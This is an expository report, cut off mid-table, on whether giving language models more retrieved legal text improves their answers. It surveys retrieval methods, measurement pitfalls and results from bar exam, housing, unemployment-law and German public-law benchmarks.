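# Does more retrieved context improve legal reasoning by language models?

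## What retrieved context is and how its effect on legal answers is measured

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents for text relevant to a question and gives that text to a language model before the model answers. Developers of legal research tools adopted it because a model working alone has only its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, which can be wrong and becomes outdated when the law changes. In 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers over a brief containing precedents that a chatbot had invented. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) opens a survey of such failures with this case. Retrieval gives the model current law to read, and the user can check the answer against the retrieved text.

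Context here means the text in the model's prompt other than the question and the instructions. Adding more can supply an exception that reverses a legal answer, but experiments have to test whether the unneeded text that comes with it does harm. Their results are easy to misread without knowing what the researchers added and what they compared it with.

### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, developers split the law into passages, often called chunks. The natural chunk is a provision, which is a numbered unit of written law such as a section or an article, but many systems use chunks of fixed length, regardless of where provisions end. *Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) compared several ways of splitting the German Civil Code, which has about 2,400 sections, using 525 everyday legal questions. Splitting by section and subsection found the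 needed law most often. Another method, which let a language model choose the boundaries, split § 112 in two. The first piece held the rule that a minor with permission to run a business can make the contracts the business requires, and the second held the exception for contracts that need a family court's approval. A system that retrieved only the first piece would give the model the rule without its exception.

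The system searches the passages by keyword, by embedding, or by both. Keyword search, usually with the BM25 formula, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. Rare words count for more, each repetition adds less than the one before, and the formula corrects for passage length. Embedding search turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings, then returns the passages nearest the question. Keyword search works less well when the question and the law use different words, as they often do. In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) measured word overlap between questions and the passages needed to answer them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.07 for US bar exam questions and 0.09 for questions on housing statutes, compared with 0.26 and 0.27 in two general-purpose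 test sets. Embedding search handles paraphrase better but can miss an exact statutory term.

Systems that run both searches have to merge two rankings. A common method scores each passage by adding 1/(c + rank) across the two lists, where c is a constant, often 60. A provision ranked first in one list and fourth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/64, about 0.0320, which puts it just behind a provision ranked second in both, which scores 2/62, about 0.0323. A slower model may then read the top candidates and reorder them. Cengiz (2026), in *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law*, searched 82,508 articles and in some versions had a language model reorder the top forty.

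The system then cuts the results off at k, the number of passages or provisions it gives the model. Cengiz set k at ten and capped the whole context at 6,000 tokens (word fragments), so a long article could lose its end or be left out altogether. The system combines the instructions, context and question into one prompt, and the model writes its answer. In the German exam benchmark that Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) present in *GPBam*, each provision comes with its citation, jurisdiction and heading, and the instructions include a warning that the selection is incomplete and partly irrelevant.

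All this happens once per question. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (de Martim, 2025) describes a model that searches in steps instead. It finds a provision, checks which version applied on the relevant date, and looks up the chapter around it before answering. Most of the experiments in this report concern systems that retrieve only once.

### An invented deposit dispute

The following case and the Rental Code that governs it are invented. A tenant moved into a flat in 2025 and paid a deposit of $1,000. The tenancy ended on 1 March 2026, and she still owes $400 in rent and $150 for heating. On 15 April, 45 days later, the landlord has returned nothing. How much must he pay back, and is the payment due?

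| Provision | Wording | Role in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Section 10, in force since 2024 | The landlord shall return the deposit within 30 days of the end of the tenancy. | Main rule (core) |
| Section 11 | Section 10 does not apply to any part of the deposit that covers unpaid rent. | Exception (core) |
| Section 2 | "Rent" means the price for the use of the premises. It does not include charges for heating or water. | Definition (core) |
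| Section 40 | Under a commercial lease, the landlord shall return the deposit within 90 days and may deduct any sum the tenant owes. | Near-miss provision |
| Former section 10, repealed at the end of 2023 | The landlord shall return the deposit within 60 days of the end of the tenancy. | Outdated law |

Some thirty further sections deal with pets, subletting and the like.

The landlord owes $600, and he is late. The money was due on 31 March under section 10, section 11 lets him keep $400, and section 2 stops him from counting the heating bill as rent. Without section 11 the answer would be $1,000, and without section 2 a reader might well count heating as rent and answer $450. These three sections are the core provisions, meaning those that determine the outcome, including any exception or definition that changes it. Which provisions are core depends on the question. For example, section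 2 would make no difference if the tenant had paid for her heating.

The other two rows can mislead a model because they look right. Section 40 is a near-miss provision, meaning it covers a closely related matter but does not govern this one. A model that followed it would answer $450, payable by 30 May, while one that followed the former section 10 would tell the tenant to wait until 30 April.

Real questions follow the same pattern. One in the test set that Prior and colleagues used concerns a tenant who left a flat in Frankfurt at the end of 2003 and had trouble getting her deposit back after the landlord changed. An acquaintance asks how long she has to claim it. The answer key lists a section on rent deposits and a section on time limits for claims, whose heading does not mention deposits.

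Suppose a system with k = 4 returns section 10, section 11, section 40 and the former section 10. Two measures describe that result:

- Retrieval recall is the share of the needed provisions that the search returned, here 2 of 3, or 67%.
- Retrieval precision is the share of the returned provisions that were needed, here 2 of 4, or 50%.

The search missed the definition of rent, which doesn't mention deposits. If k rises to 8 and the search also retrieves section 2 and three sections on pets and subletting, recall rises to 100% and precision falls to 3 of 8, or 38%. If the ranking stays the same, raising k can't lower recall, but it usually lowers precision.

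Published figures need careful reading because researchers count differently. Zheng and colleagues report that one embedding model put at least one needed statute in its top ten for 50.6% of housing questions, but all the needed statutes for only 24.4%. The four-provision result above would count as a success only under the first measure. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, count characters of text, so a long irrelevant passage lowers precision more than a short one. The number of provisions a search may return also limits recall. The model solutions in the German benchmark cite 52 provisions on average, so a search limited to ten cannot exceed about 19% recall.

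Studies also differ in which provisions they count as needed. Zubaer and colleagues count everything the model solution cites, whereas the Polish exam key names a single article for all but six of 300 questions. Neither list quite identifies the core provisions, since neither study removed provisions one at a time to see whether the right answer changed. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Beyond Case Law*. They generated multiple-choice questions from pairs of linked provisions in Korean fire-safety law and discarded 1,076 that could be answered from the first provision alone.

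### Why law is a hard case

Much of the difficulty is that legal provisions depend on each other. A section of the German Civil Code on defective goods sets out the buyer's remedies by citing other sections by number. Other dependencies aren't cited. Prior and colleagues note that the word "consumer" brings in the legal definition in § 13 without any reference to it. Chae and colleagues reproduce a real fire-safety inquiry about how to measure a floor with an open corridor. The obvious provision is easy to find, but its method of measuring area comes from a decree under the Building Act.

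A rule's rank in the legal hierarchy also matters. Korean fire-safety rules run from an act through a decree and a rule down to technical standards, and a question tends to share its vocabulary with the act while the number that answers it is in a standard. Dates matter too, and De Martim notes in a survey that similarity of meaning cannot show whether a rule was in force on a given day. The two versions of section 10 in the invented code differ by one number, so a search would rate them about equally relevant. Amending statutes make this worse because they often give only the new wording, and someone has to piece together the text that applied on an earlier date.

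### What "more context" can mean

In the deposit case, raising k from 4 to 8 adds three irrelevant sections and a definition that changes the answer. If the model then does better or worse, we can't tell why from the change in k alone. A longer context can include at least five kinds of material, and we have no reason to expect them all to have the same effect.

Ideally, additional context contains more of the provisions needed to answer the question, but these are hard to retrieve. *Structure and Lineage Evidence for Vietnamese Statutory Article Retrieval on DRiLL* (2026) reports a retrieval score for Vietnamese statutes that combines recall and precision, with more weight on recall. The better of its two systems scored 71.9% on questions that needed one article and 46.4% on those that needed three or more.

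Everything else in the context is a potential distractor, meaning text that the answer does not require and that may draw the model away from it. Unrelated text, such as the section on pets, is presumably easier to ignore than near-miss provisions, which resemble the right ones. Search systems tend to return near-misses because of that resemblance. In a pool of 362 non-disclosure agreements, Reuter and colleagues found that a standard system took over 95% of its passages from the wrong agreement. Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026) create near-misses for *CALRK-Bench* by taking provisions that Korean courts have cited alongside the right one and keeping those that would lead to a conflicting conclusion.

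Outdated or conflicting law is a separate problem because it puts two answers in the context. A test on medical exam questions suggests that the form of the conflict matters. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) changed a single document in contexts that had contained the answer. Accuracy fell from 35.1% to 22.8% with a conflicting document and to 24.6% with an adversarial one. Documents that only negated the right passage often lowered accuracy less, perhaps because the model could still copy the correct name from them.

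Commentary, such as a court headnote or a textbook, can show how lawyers apply a rule, which the rule's own text seldom does, but it doesn't bind anyone in the way a statute does. Official texts can combine binding rules with guidance on interpreting them. *StrucChunk* (2026) points out that in the EU's data protection regulation, the articles impose obligations, while 173 recitals help to interpret them and carry a different legal weight.

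### Comparisons that isolate an effect

Four test conditions do most of the work in this research. Applied to the deposit case, they look like this:

| Condition | Context the model receives |
|---|---|
| Closed-book | None |
| Ordinary retrieval | Whatever the search returns: sections 10, 11 and 40 and the former section 10 |
| Oracle | The right provisions, taken from the answer key: sections 2, 10 and 11 |
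| Padded oracle | Sections 2, 10 and 11, plus distractors |

The gap between closed-book and oracle is what the right law is worth to a model when search cannot fail. Cengiz uses it as a yardstick for ordinary retrieval:

share of possible gain = (retrieval − closed-book) / (oracle − closed-book)

The model named the right Polish article for 47.0% of questions with no context, 66.0% with plain keyword search, and 70.3% with the oracle. Keyword search therefore achieved about four-fifths of the oracle's improvement over no context. This fraction is negative if retrieved text makes the model less accurate than it is with no text.

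Ordinary retrieval can score below the oracle because provisions are missing or because there are surplus ones. The padded oracle separates these causes by keeping the needed provisions the same, so any loss comes from the added text. Added text also makes the prompt longer, and separating the effect of length from distraction takes further controls. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) applies this logic to single questions on general topics. The model first gets only the web pages that hold the answer. If it fails, the study records a failure of interpretation. If it succeeds but then fails once the originally retrieved pages are back in the context, the study records distraction.

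Researchers also test models without the law needed to answer. Chae and colleagues withhold one of two linked provisions and check whether the model responds that it can't answer. Cengiz uses two controls, one with randomly chosen articles from the right statute and one with randomly chosen articles from any statute.

Other changes to the prompt can confound these comparisons. When Zubaer and colleagues added provisions to the prompt, they also changed the instructions. They could bound the effect of this change because they ran a further control that named the right provisions but left out their text. Scores on the three models tested changed by between −0.2 and +0.6 points out of 100, so the new instructions probably mattered little. In the same study, raising k from ten to fifty improved some models' scores on German exams and lowered others', a result that would be hard to interpret without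 the study's oracle condition.

### What gets scored

The simplest outcome to measure is whether the final answer is right. This is easy to check, but a right answer can hide mistakes. A model that overlooked the tenant's heating bill would still arrive at $600. On multiple-choice exams, a strong model may also have little room to improve. Cengiz's model got 92.7% right closed-book and 94.3% with the oracle on the Polish exam, which offers three options per question, so we can learn almost nothing about retrieval from answer accuracy on that exam.

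Scoring the written reasoning comes closer to measuring what lawyers care about, but the scores are less certain. Zubaer and colleagues have three language models compare each essay with an expert solution, and take the median score. As expected, the expert solution itself scores 100 and an expert solution to a different case scores 0. But no human examiner has graded the essays, so the scores in between depend on the three models' judgment.

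Citations can be scored separately from answers. Cengiz checks the first provision the model names as its legal basis against the official key. A match shows that the model named the right law, but not that the citation is faithful, meaning that the cited source influenced the answer.

Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, combine several of these checks by testing whether the answer is correct, whether the retrieved text supports it, and whether the search found the one passage marked as needed. An unsupported answer counts as a hallucination even if it is correct. A supported but wrong answer is a retrieval error if the marked passage is missing and a reasoning error if it is there. The scheme fits questions that depend on one passage. In the deposit case, a model that had sections 10 and 11 but no definition of rent might answer $450. The scheme would attribute that error to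 the search or to the model depending on which of the three core provisions the researchers had marked.

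## Bar exam, housing and labor law: where retrieval helps and where it does not

Zheng and colleagues built two test sets, one of questions about housing law and one of questions from the US bar exam. When they added retrieved text to the prompt of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, its score rose by 23.5 percentage points on the housing questions and by half a point on the bar exam questions. It is broadly true that retrieval helps with some legal questions and not others, but several other factors also contribute to this gap.

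### The two test sets

Bar Exam QA consists of multiple-choice questions from the multistate bar exam, which law graduates take to qualify for practice. Each question describes an invented dispute and offers four answers. There are 1,195 questions from past exams and 1,815 from a 2013 preparation book. The system searches about 857,000 passages, including paragraphs from court decisions from 2019 to 2021 and entries from a legal encyclopedia. For each past exam question, a law student researched the governing rule and marked a short statement of it as the right passage. For questions from the preparation book, the right passage is the explanation in the book's answer key.

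Housing Statute QA has 6,853 yes-or-no questions about eviction law in more than 50 US jurisdictions. Zheng and colleagues adapted them from a database that legal researchers had compiled by reading the statutes. One question is whether Alabama law specifies rebuttals for tenants facing eviction. For each question, the system searches only that jurisdiction's statutes, which still leaves between about 10,700 and 156,000 passages.

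The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the oracle condition, the model received the passages that annotators had marked. The "machine-written rule" is a statement of the likely law that GPT-3.5 (June 2023) wrote from its parametric knowledge, without any retrieved law. The ranges for Llama 3 8B, a small open model from April 2024, cover ten search methods.

| Model and test | Closed-book | Machine-written rule | Retrieved passage | Oracle |
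|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, bar exam | 49.7 | 47.9 | 50.2 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, housing | 48.2 | 68.5 | 71.7 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, bar exam | 37.8 | 42.7 | 39.1–42.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, housing | 58.8 | 70.2 | 67.3–70.3 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3 70B, bar exam | 52.2 | – | – | 68.8 |

For GPT-4o-mini, retrieval achieved 79% of the possible gain on housing questions (23.5 of 29.8 points) and 4% on bar questions (0.5 of 13.0).

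The 4% is largely due to poor search results. The search ranked the marked passage first for only 2.8% of bar questions and put it in the top ten for 14%. On housing questions, it ranked a marked statute first 30% of the time. These rates probably understate the search's quality a little, since courts restate common rules in many decisions and an unmarked paragraph may be just as useful. But the retrieved-passage score on the bar exam still mostly measures how a model does when given irrelevant case law. The oracle is a better test of whether the right law helps, and it improved scores by 13 to 20 points, depending on the model. Even with the right passage in its prompt, though, GPT-4o-mini got more than a third of the questions wrong.

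Most of the housing gain was also possible without retrieval. GPT-4o-mini scored 68.5% with the machine-written rule, so it got about 20 points of its 23.5-point gain without any statute. For Llama 3 8B, the machine-written rule did as well as the best search. GPT-3.5 may have known a fair amount of eviction law. Or a model may lean heavily toward one answer when it gets a yes-or-no question about an obscure statute with no legal text, and any text on the subject may correct that. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

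### Looking up a rule and applying one

Zheng and colleagues include a bar question that shows how much work remains after a successful search. Pauline, a prominent campaigner in the women's liberation movement, has a baby and announces that she won't name the father. A newspaper then truthfully reports that people had once spread rumors about who Pauline's own father was. She sues for invasion of privacy.

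When the researchers had GPT-3.5 reason about this case, it wrote that the truth of the report was a valid defense. According to the marked passage, truth is no defense to a claim of this kind, so retrieval could have corrected a plain mistake about the law. But the passage also describes a defense of legitimate public interest, which depends on whether the person has made herself a public figure and may weaken over time. The model would still have to determine whether a campaigner who publicized her baby had made her own parentage newsworthy, which it could not do from any general passage about privacy law.

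This is the difference between rule lookup and rule application. A lookup question asks what the law provides, so the right text more or less contains the answer. An application question supplies facts and asks for the result, so the reader also has to match the facts to the rule and notice any exception. In the invented deposit dispute, section 10 answers the lookup question "How long does a landlord have to return a deposit?", while "How much must he pay back?" is an application question.

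The distinction explains a good part of the contrast between the two test sets, though less than the raw scores suggest. Guessing earns 25% on the four-option bar exam questions and 50% on the yes-or-no housing questions. With the right passage, GPT-4o-mini covered 50% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score on the bar exam and 56% on housing. The test sets differed more in what the model knew beforehand. Closed-book, it covered a third of that distance on the bar exam and none of it on housing. It had presumably seen a lot of general American law in training and much less about the eviction statutes of particular states, so retrieval had more to add on housing.

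Housing questions also require some interpretation, such as recognizing that a "defense" or a "counterclaim" in the Alabama code counts as a rebuttal. Some errors may come from the test itself. Zheng and colleagues split multiple-answer survey questions into separate yes-or-no questions, and a statute marked as relevant to the original question does not always apply to each new one.

### Newer models and other bar exams

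The bar exam result has held up with a newer model and a live web search. In *L-MARS*, Yuan and Wang (2025) ran GPT-4o-mini on 594 of the past exam questions. It scored 55.2% without search and 55.9% or 54.4% with it, depending on the search provider. They then gave 100 questions to GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model, which scored 74% without search, 71% after a single search, and 76% when a second model checked the evidence and ordered further searches. Those three scores have margins of error of roughly nine points either way, so the differences between them mean little.

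Yuan and Wang also wrote 50 questions about recent changes in the law, such as the current status of an executive order on AI from the Biden administration. GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 84% to between 90% and 92% with search. That fits the lookup account, since the model can't have learned about changes made after its training, but the gain is only three or four questions.

Retrieval appears to help on the Japanese bar exam. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) reports scores for Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 open model, on the exam's short-answer part, which is worth 175 points. On the exams of 2019 to 2023, the model scored between 69 and 94 without retrieval and between 104 and 131 with it. On the 2026 exam it scored 88 without retrieval and 104 with it, while human candidates averaged 118.1. Repeated runs of one system can differ by 10 to 16 points on a single exam paper, so the 2026 gain alone might be luck.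 The earlier results are stronger evidence, because the lowest score with retrieval is higher than the highest score without it. Retrieval probably helps more here than on the US exam because the Japanese short-answer part largely tests whether statements about the codes and case law are correct, which is close to lookup.

The essay part of the same exam mostly tests application of the law, and the right statutes helped one model much more than another. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), experts selected the relevant statutes and graded the answers. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, rose from 30.4 to 37.1 out of 100 when it received the statutes along with worked examples. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, rose only from 29.4 to 30.5. Its score rose in constitutional law and fell in commercial law, but each subject average covers only three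 essays. Across all models and settings, 9% of answers were adequate and 5% were good. The low scores have several possible causes, but a lack of statutory text was evidently not the main one for o3. Supplying five times as many provisions also brought little gain on the German public-law exams.

### Unemployment insurance in fifty states

Labor law offers a larger test of a task close to lookup. Every year, lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws and publish the results in some 200 pages of tables. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, turned the 2023 edition into a benchmark called LaborBench. They tested a retrieval system on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a state defines "employer" differently from the federal statute. The system searched state statutes and regulations on unemployment insurance,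 found the five closest chunks, and gave the model the full sections containing them.

The models, all from 2024, are GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3. Precision and recall in this study describe the models' answers, unlike the retrieval measures used so far. Recall is the share of existing laws for which the model answered yes, and precision is the share of its yes answers that were right.

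| Average result | Closed-book | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.536 | 0.656 |
| Precision | 0.452 | 0.567 |
| Recall | 0.515 | 0.806 |

Recall rose by 29 points and precision by less than 12. The figures imply that the right answer is yes for about 42% of the questions, or 420 out of 1,000. (A program that always answered no would be right 58% of the time, which beats the closed-book models.) Without retrieval, the models correctly answered yes to about 220 of those 420 questions and wrongly answered yes to about 260 others. With retrieval, correct yes answers rose to about 340, while wrong ones stayed at about 260. Precision rose only because the additional correct answers reduced the share of yes answers that were wrong.

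Hariri and Ho conclude that retrieval supplies missing knowledge but does little to help a model judge whether a provision answers the question. That seems largely right. A retrieved provision on the right topic gives the model a basis for answering yes, but to answer no correctly, the model has to see that a related provision falls short of what the question asks, which is closer to applying the law. Gemini 1.5 Flash made this sort of mistake when it compared Colorado's definition of an employer with the federal one. Both definitions depend on whether someone was employed on 20 days, each in a different week, but the model read the federal threshold as 20 weeks.

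The averages exaggerate the pattern, though, because the closed-book models behaved very differently. Gemini 1.5 Flash hardly ever answered yes without retrieved text, and its recall rose from 0.114 to 0.616 with OpenAI's embedding search. With the same search, GPT-4o mini's recall rose from 0.758 to 0.889 and its precision from 0.450 to 0.555, so the two gains were nearly equal. Claude and Llama appear only in the results with retrieval, which further complicates the comparison. Gemini's low rate of yes answers also makes it more plausible that some of the housing gain came from correcting a bias toward one answer.

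These models probably had more trouble reading the law than finding it. Hariri and Ho manually checked only 30 outputs, but the five retrieved sections included the right one in 93% of them. Even when the model cited the right section, its answer was correct only 79% of the time.

The answer key also contained errors. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested a research tool called STARA on 1,647 LaborBench questions. In 181 cases the tool reported a law that the Department's tables did not list. The researchers checked all 181 and found that the Department's lawyers had missed an existing law in 135 of them. Some of the apparent false reports in the earlier experiment were therefore probably correct, and the true precision was probably somewhat higher than 0.567. It is hard to say how much higher, because errors in the key may explain a far smaller share of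 weaker systems' apparent mistakes. For Westlaw AI, a commercial tool, the researchers examined three types of question and found that only 5 of 47 apparent false reports were correct.

The remaining mistakes often involved provisions that were related to the question but did not answer it. One question was whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. STARA wrongly answered yes for Michigan, based on a section that lets the state share information with the federal department that runs the food stamp program. Westlaw AI wrongly reported such a power in 20 states, sometimes based on laws about deducting child support.

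STARA's overall accuracy was 83%, compared with 58% for Westlaw AI, 64% for Lexis+ AI, and 66% for the best ordinary retrieval system from the earlier study. Its accuracy rose to 92% after the researchers corrected the answer key, but they corrected only STARA's results, and some of them had helped to develop it. The tool goes through a state's unemployment code with definitions and cross-references attached to each provision, and a language model judges which provisions are relevant. A survey of all fifty states takes about 3.3 hours per question if the tool runs one task at a time. STARA processes far more law than a system that retrieves five sections, but it filters that law before answering. Its gains could come from the wider coverage, the added definitions or the filtering, and the researchers did not test these separately.

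### The strongest case for better search

Butler and Butler make the strongest claim for retrieval, arguing that it "sets the ceiling" on how well many legal AI systems perform. Their Legal RAG Bench, published in March 2026, uses 4,876 passages from the Criminal Charge Book, a guide for judges in the Australian state of Victoria. They picked passages at random and wrote 100 questions, each meant to require one particular passage and worded as differently from it as they could manage. The answers are free text rather than multiple choice.

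The experiment tests every question with each combination of three embedding models, which handle the search, and two answering models, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). We can therefore compare results when only the embedding model or only the answering model changes.

| Embedding model | Marked passage found | Correct answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct answers, GPT-5.2 |
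|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86 | 95 | 93 |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 52 | 77 | 76 |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53 | 75 | 73 |

Switching from OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Large to Kanon 2 Embedder raised the number of correct answers by 17.5 on average. Switching from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it by 1.6, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Better search also reduced hallucinations, defined here as answers that the retrieved text did not support. The hallucination rate was on average 6.75 percentage points lower with Kanon than with the other two embedding models. Most of this reduction came from GPT-5.2. The retrieved text supported 97% of its answers with Kanon, but only 87% and 82% with the others, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed between 92% and 96%. GPT-5.2 was apparently more inclined to answer from its own knowledge when the search returned poor material. Many errors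 that the answering model seems to have invented may therefore start with a failed search. When the search improved, the answering model's mistakes made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

The authors founded Isaacus, which makes Kanon 2 Embedder and sponsored the benchmark. They disclose this and have released their data and code, so others can check the result. It would still be good to see an independent group repeat the comparison. GPT-5.2 graded all the answers, including its own, although the authors' review found its grading 99% accurate.

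The results don't quite support the idea that retrieval sets a ceiling on accuracy. In all six combinations, the model gave more correct answers than the search found marked passages. With Text Embedding 3 Large, for example, the search found 52 marked passages and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77 answers right. Other passages in the book may have contained the same law, or the model may have already known the answer. The study has no closed-book condition, so we can't tell which. Finding 34 more marked passages produced 17.5 more correct answers, or about one for every two passages.

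The comparison between search and answering model also depends on which models the study tested. It used two leading answering models of about the same age, but three embedding models that differed widely in quality on this material. Including a small answering model from 2024 might have made the choice of answering model matter a good deal more.

### Finding the right passage and adding more passages

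Butler and Butler changed which passages the system found but kept the number of passages in the prompt the same. This result is therefore consistent with the idea that a larger volume of law does not improve answers.

In the deposit case, a better search could leave k at 4 and return the definition of rent in place of the near-miss section 40. Retrieval recall would rise to 100%, as it did when k went up to 8, but precision would rise from 50% to 75% instead of falling. Legal RAG Bench is evidence for this kind of change. It doesn't show whether raising k alone would help or harm.

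Better search does not always produce better answers. In the housing experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the weakest embedding model ranked a marked statute first for 9% of questions and the strongest did so for 25%, but Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose only from 67.6% to 70.3%. The model scored 58.8% without retrieval, so most of the benefit came with the weakest search, even though the text it found was usually not the marked statute. The housing questions are yes-or-no, so a model can answer correctly from a roughly relevant provision, or by luck. The questions in Legal RAG Bench require a specific point of law in free text, which may be why finding the exact passage mattered more there.

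Zheng and colleagues also gave Llama 3 8B more passages to choose from. The model read each of the top ten separately, and the researchers kept the answer in which it was most confident. This differs from putting ten passages in one prompt, but it does test whether the model can pick out useful law when the search returns more of it. With every search method, accuracy rose by one to three points on the bar exam but fell on housing, by up to 3.5 points. Housing accuracy fell even though the top ten contained a marked statute far more often than the top result did. The model's confidence was evidently a poor guide to which statute governed the question.

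*Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026) found little difference between keyword and embedding search, which seems at first to contradict Legal RAG Bench. The study tested nine smaller models released between 2023 and 2025: seven open models with 3 to 9 billion active parameters, GPT-4o-mini, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models classified statements about contracts, picked the holding that a court opinion cites, and predicted which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated. They averaged 37.1% with keyword search and 36.8% with embedding search. Only one of 27 paired comparisons showed a clear difference, about what chance would produce. Vaddi suggests that the bottleneck is how models use the retrieved text rather than how well the system searches.

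The experiment can't establish that, because there was no right passage to find. The three retrieved passages came from the datasets' own training examples, not from a collection of governing law. A model reading one contract was given extracts from other contracts, and a model looking for a holding was given other court opinions. The study also did not measure whether either search returned anything useful. Two searches may well score the same if neither can find what the model needs. They may also do so if they are about equally good, as Text Embedding 3 Large and Gemini Embedding 001 nearly were in Legal RAG Bench. The results don't rule out that a much better search would make a real difference where the collection contains the answer.

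In Vaddi's tests, the effect of retrieval depended on the task. On the contract task, average accuracy rose from 57.0% without retrieval to 62.7% with keyword search. Part of this gain may be an artifact, since the prompts with retrieval also allowed the models twice as much output, and one model had often failed to give a readable answer. On the task of choosing a holding, accuracy fell from 53.7% to 45.6% with keyword search and 45.0% with embedding search. Passages from other cases seem to have distracted the models from an excerpt they handled better on its own. On the Polish bar entrance exam, a model likewise did worse with the wrong provisions than with none.

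## German public-law exams: five times more provisions and little gain

Legal RAG Bench left open whether retrieving more passages, with nothing else changed, would improve answers. In November 2026, Zubaer and colleagues tested this on German exams by giving seven models either ten or fifty provisions found by the same search for the same cases. They also tested whether ten provisions from the answer key would help as much as the full set.

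### What the exams ask for

Their benchmark, GPBam, has 81 cases from a course at the University of Passau in Bavaria that prepares students for the state exam in public law. Students have four hours to write a full legal opinion. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes the form of these opinions in German legal education. For each issue, the writer states the rule to be examined, defines its elements, matches the facts to each element, and only then gives the result.

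The GPBam cases are private, but *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a mock exam that gives an idea of them. A city council bans pigeon feeding, although the ban was not on the meeting agenda. A resident keeps feeding the pigeons, the city orders him to stop, and he sues. The student has to assess his chances, which means examining both the order and the validity of the ban behind it. This raises many further issues, which helps explain why the average GPBam solution has 52 provisions. Each issue can have its own core provisions, whereas the whole deposit dispute had three.

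GPT-oss-120b, Qwen3.6 35B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge the opinions. They score in steps of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the study converts to 0 to 100. Each step is therefore 10 points, so an average gain of 0.7 points is equivalent to about six of the 81 opinions moving up one step.

Without retrieval, 32 models scored between 4.8 and 76.4, with a median of about 30. Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 76.4, followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash at 67.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 43.8. To save money, the researchers tested only seven models with retrieval, all of them open models that had scored between 22.0 and 43.8 without it.

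### Eight ways of supplying the law

The collection contains 113,362 provisions of federal and Bavarian law. Searching it with the raw text of a case works badly, so a model first rewrites each case as three to five legal concepts or questions. This triples retrieval recall at k = 50. The study then compares eight retrieval methods built from these parts:

- Hybrid search merges keyword and embedding results. One version has a further model rerank them.
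- Provision naming doesn't involve a search. A model lists the provisions it thinks apply, and the system looks up their text by number. Hybrid search can fill the remaining places.
- Headnotes are summaries of court decisions, about 40 words long and mostly written by a legal publisher. One method puts the headnotes themselves in the prompt. Another looks up the provisions listed with twenty retrieved headnotes.

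The recall column shows what share of the provisions cited in the expert solutions each method returned. We calculated the average scores from the published results for the seven models.

| Context | k | Recall | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | – | – | 30.4 |
| Hybrid search | 10 | 3.5% | 29.9 |
| Hybrid search, reranked | 10 | 5.3% | 30.3 |
| Headnote text | 10 | 6.3% | 30.9 |
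| Named provisions only | up to 10 | 9.0% | 31.7 |
| Named provisions + hybrid search | 10 | 9.6% | 31.1 |
| Hybrid search | 50 | 8.5% | 30.6 |
| Named provisions + hybrid search | 50 | 16.5% | 30.9 |
| Named provisions + headnote lookup + hybrid search | 50 | 23.9% | 31.5 |
| Oracle | all available | 91.3% | 34.4 |

Zubaer and colleagues describe the spread in recall as nearly threefold, which is true at each value of k. Recall ranges from 3.5% to 9.6% at k = 10 and from 8.5% to 23.9% at k = 50. Across all eight methods, recall varies almost sevenfold, but the average scores differ by less than two points.

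Supplying only the named provisions produced the highest average score. This method gave the model at most ten provisions on average, about five of which were in the solution. The method with the highest recall supplied up to fifty, including about twelve from the solution, and scored 0.2 points lower on average. That difference is too small to rank the two methods, but it gives no reason to prefer the larger selection.

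Relying on a model's memory of which provisions apply works better than searching the law itself. One reason is that exam cases raise doctrines that statutes seldom mention by name, such as the *Rücksichtnahmegebot*, a duty to show consideration for neighbors in building law. In the study's collections, such terms occur in 0.39% of statute passages and 38.5% of court decisions. This difference in vocabulary is also why looking up provisions through headnotes improved recall.

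Expanding the collection of statutes helped little. State law accounts for 39% of the provisions cited in the solutions, so a search of federal law alone could find at most 54% of them. Adding the Bavarian statutes raised that limit to 91%. But the share that hybrid search found at k = 10 rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%, and the scores of the five models tested changed by between −0.8 and +1.8 points.

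### From ten provisions to fifty

The instructions are the same at k = 10 and k = 50, so comparing these two is cleaner than comparing either with the closed-book scores. We again calculated the changes below ourselves.

| Model | Hybrid, k = 10 | Hybrid, k = 50 | Change | Named + hybrid, k = 10 | Named + hybrid, k = 50 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.06 | 44.81 | −0.25 | 42.78 | 43.15 | +0.37 |
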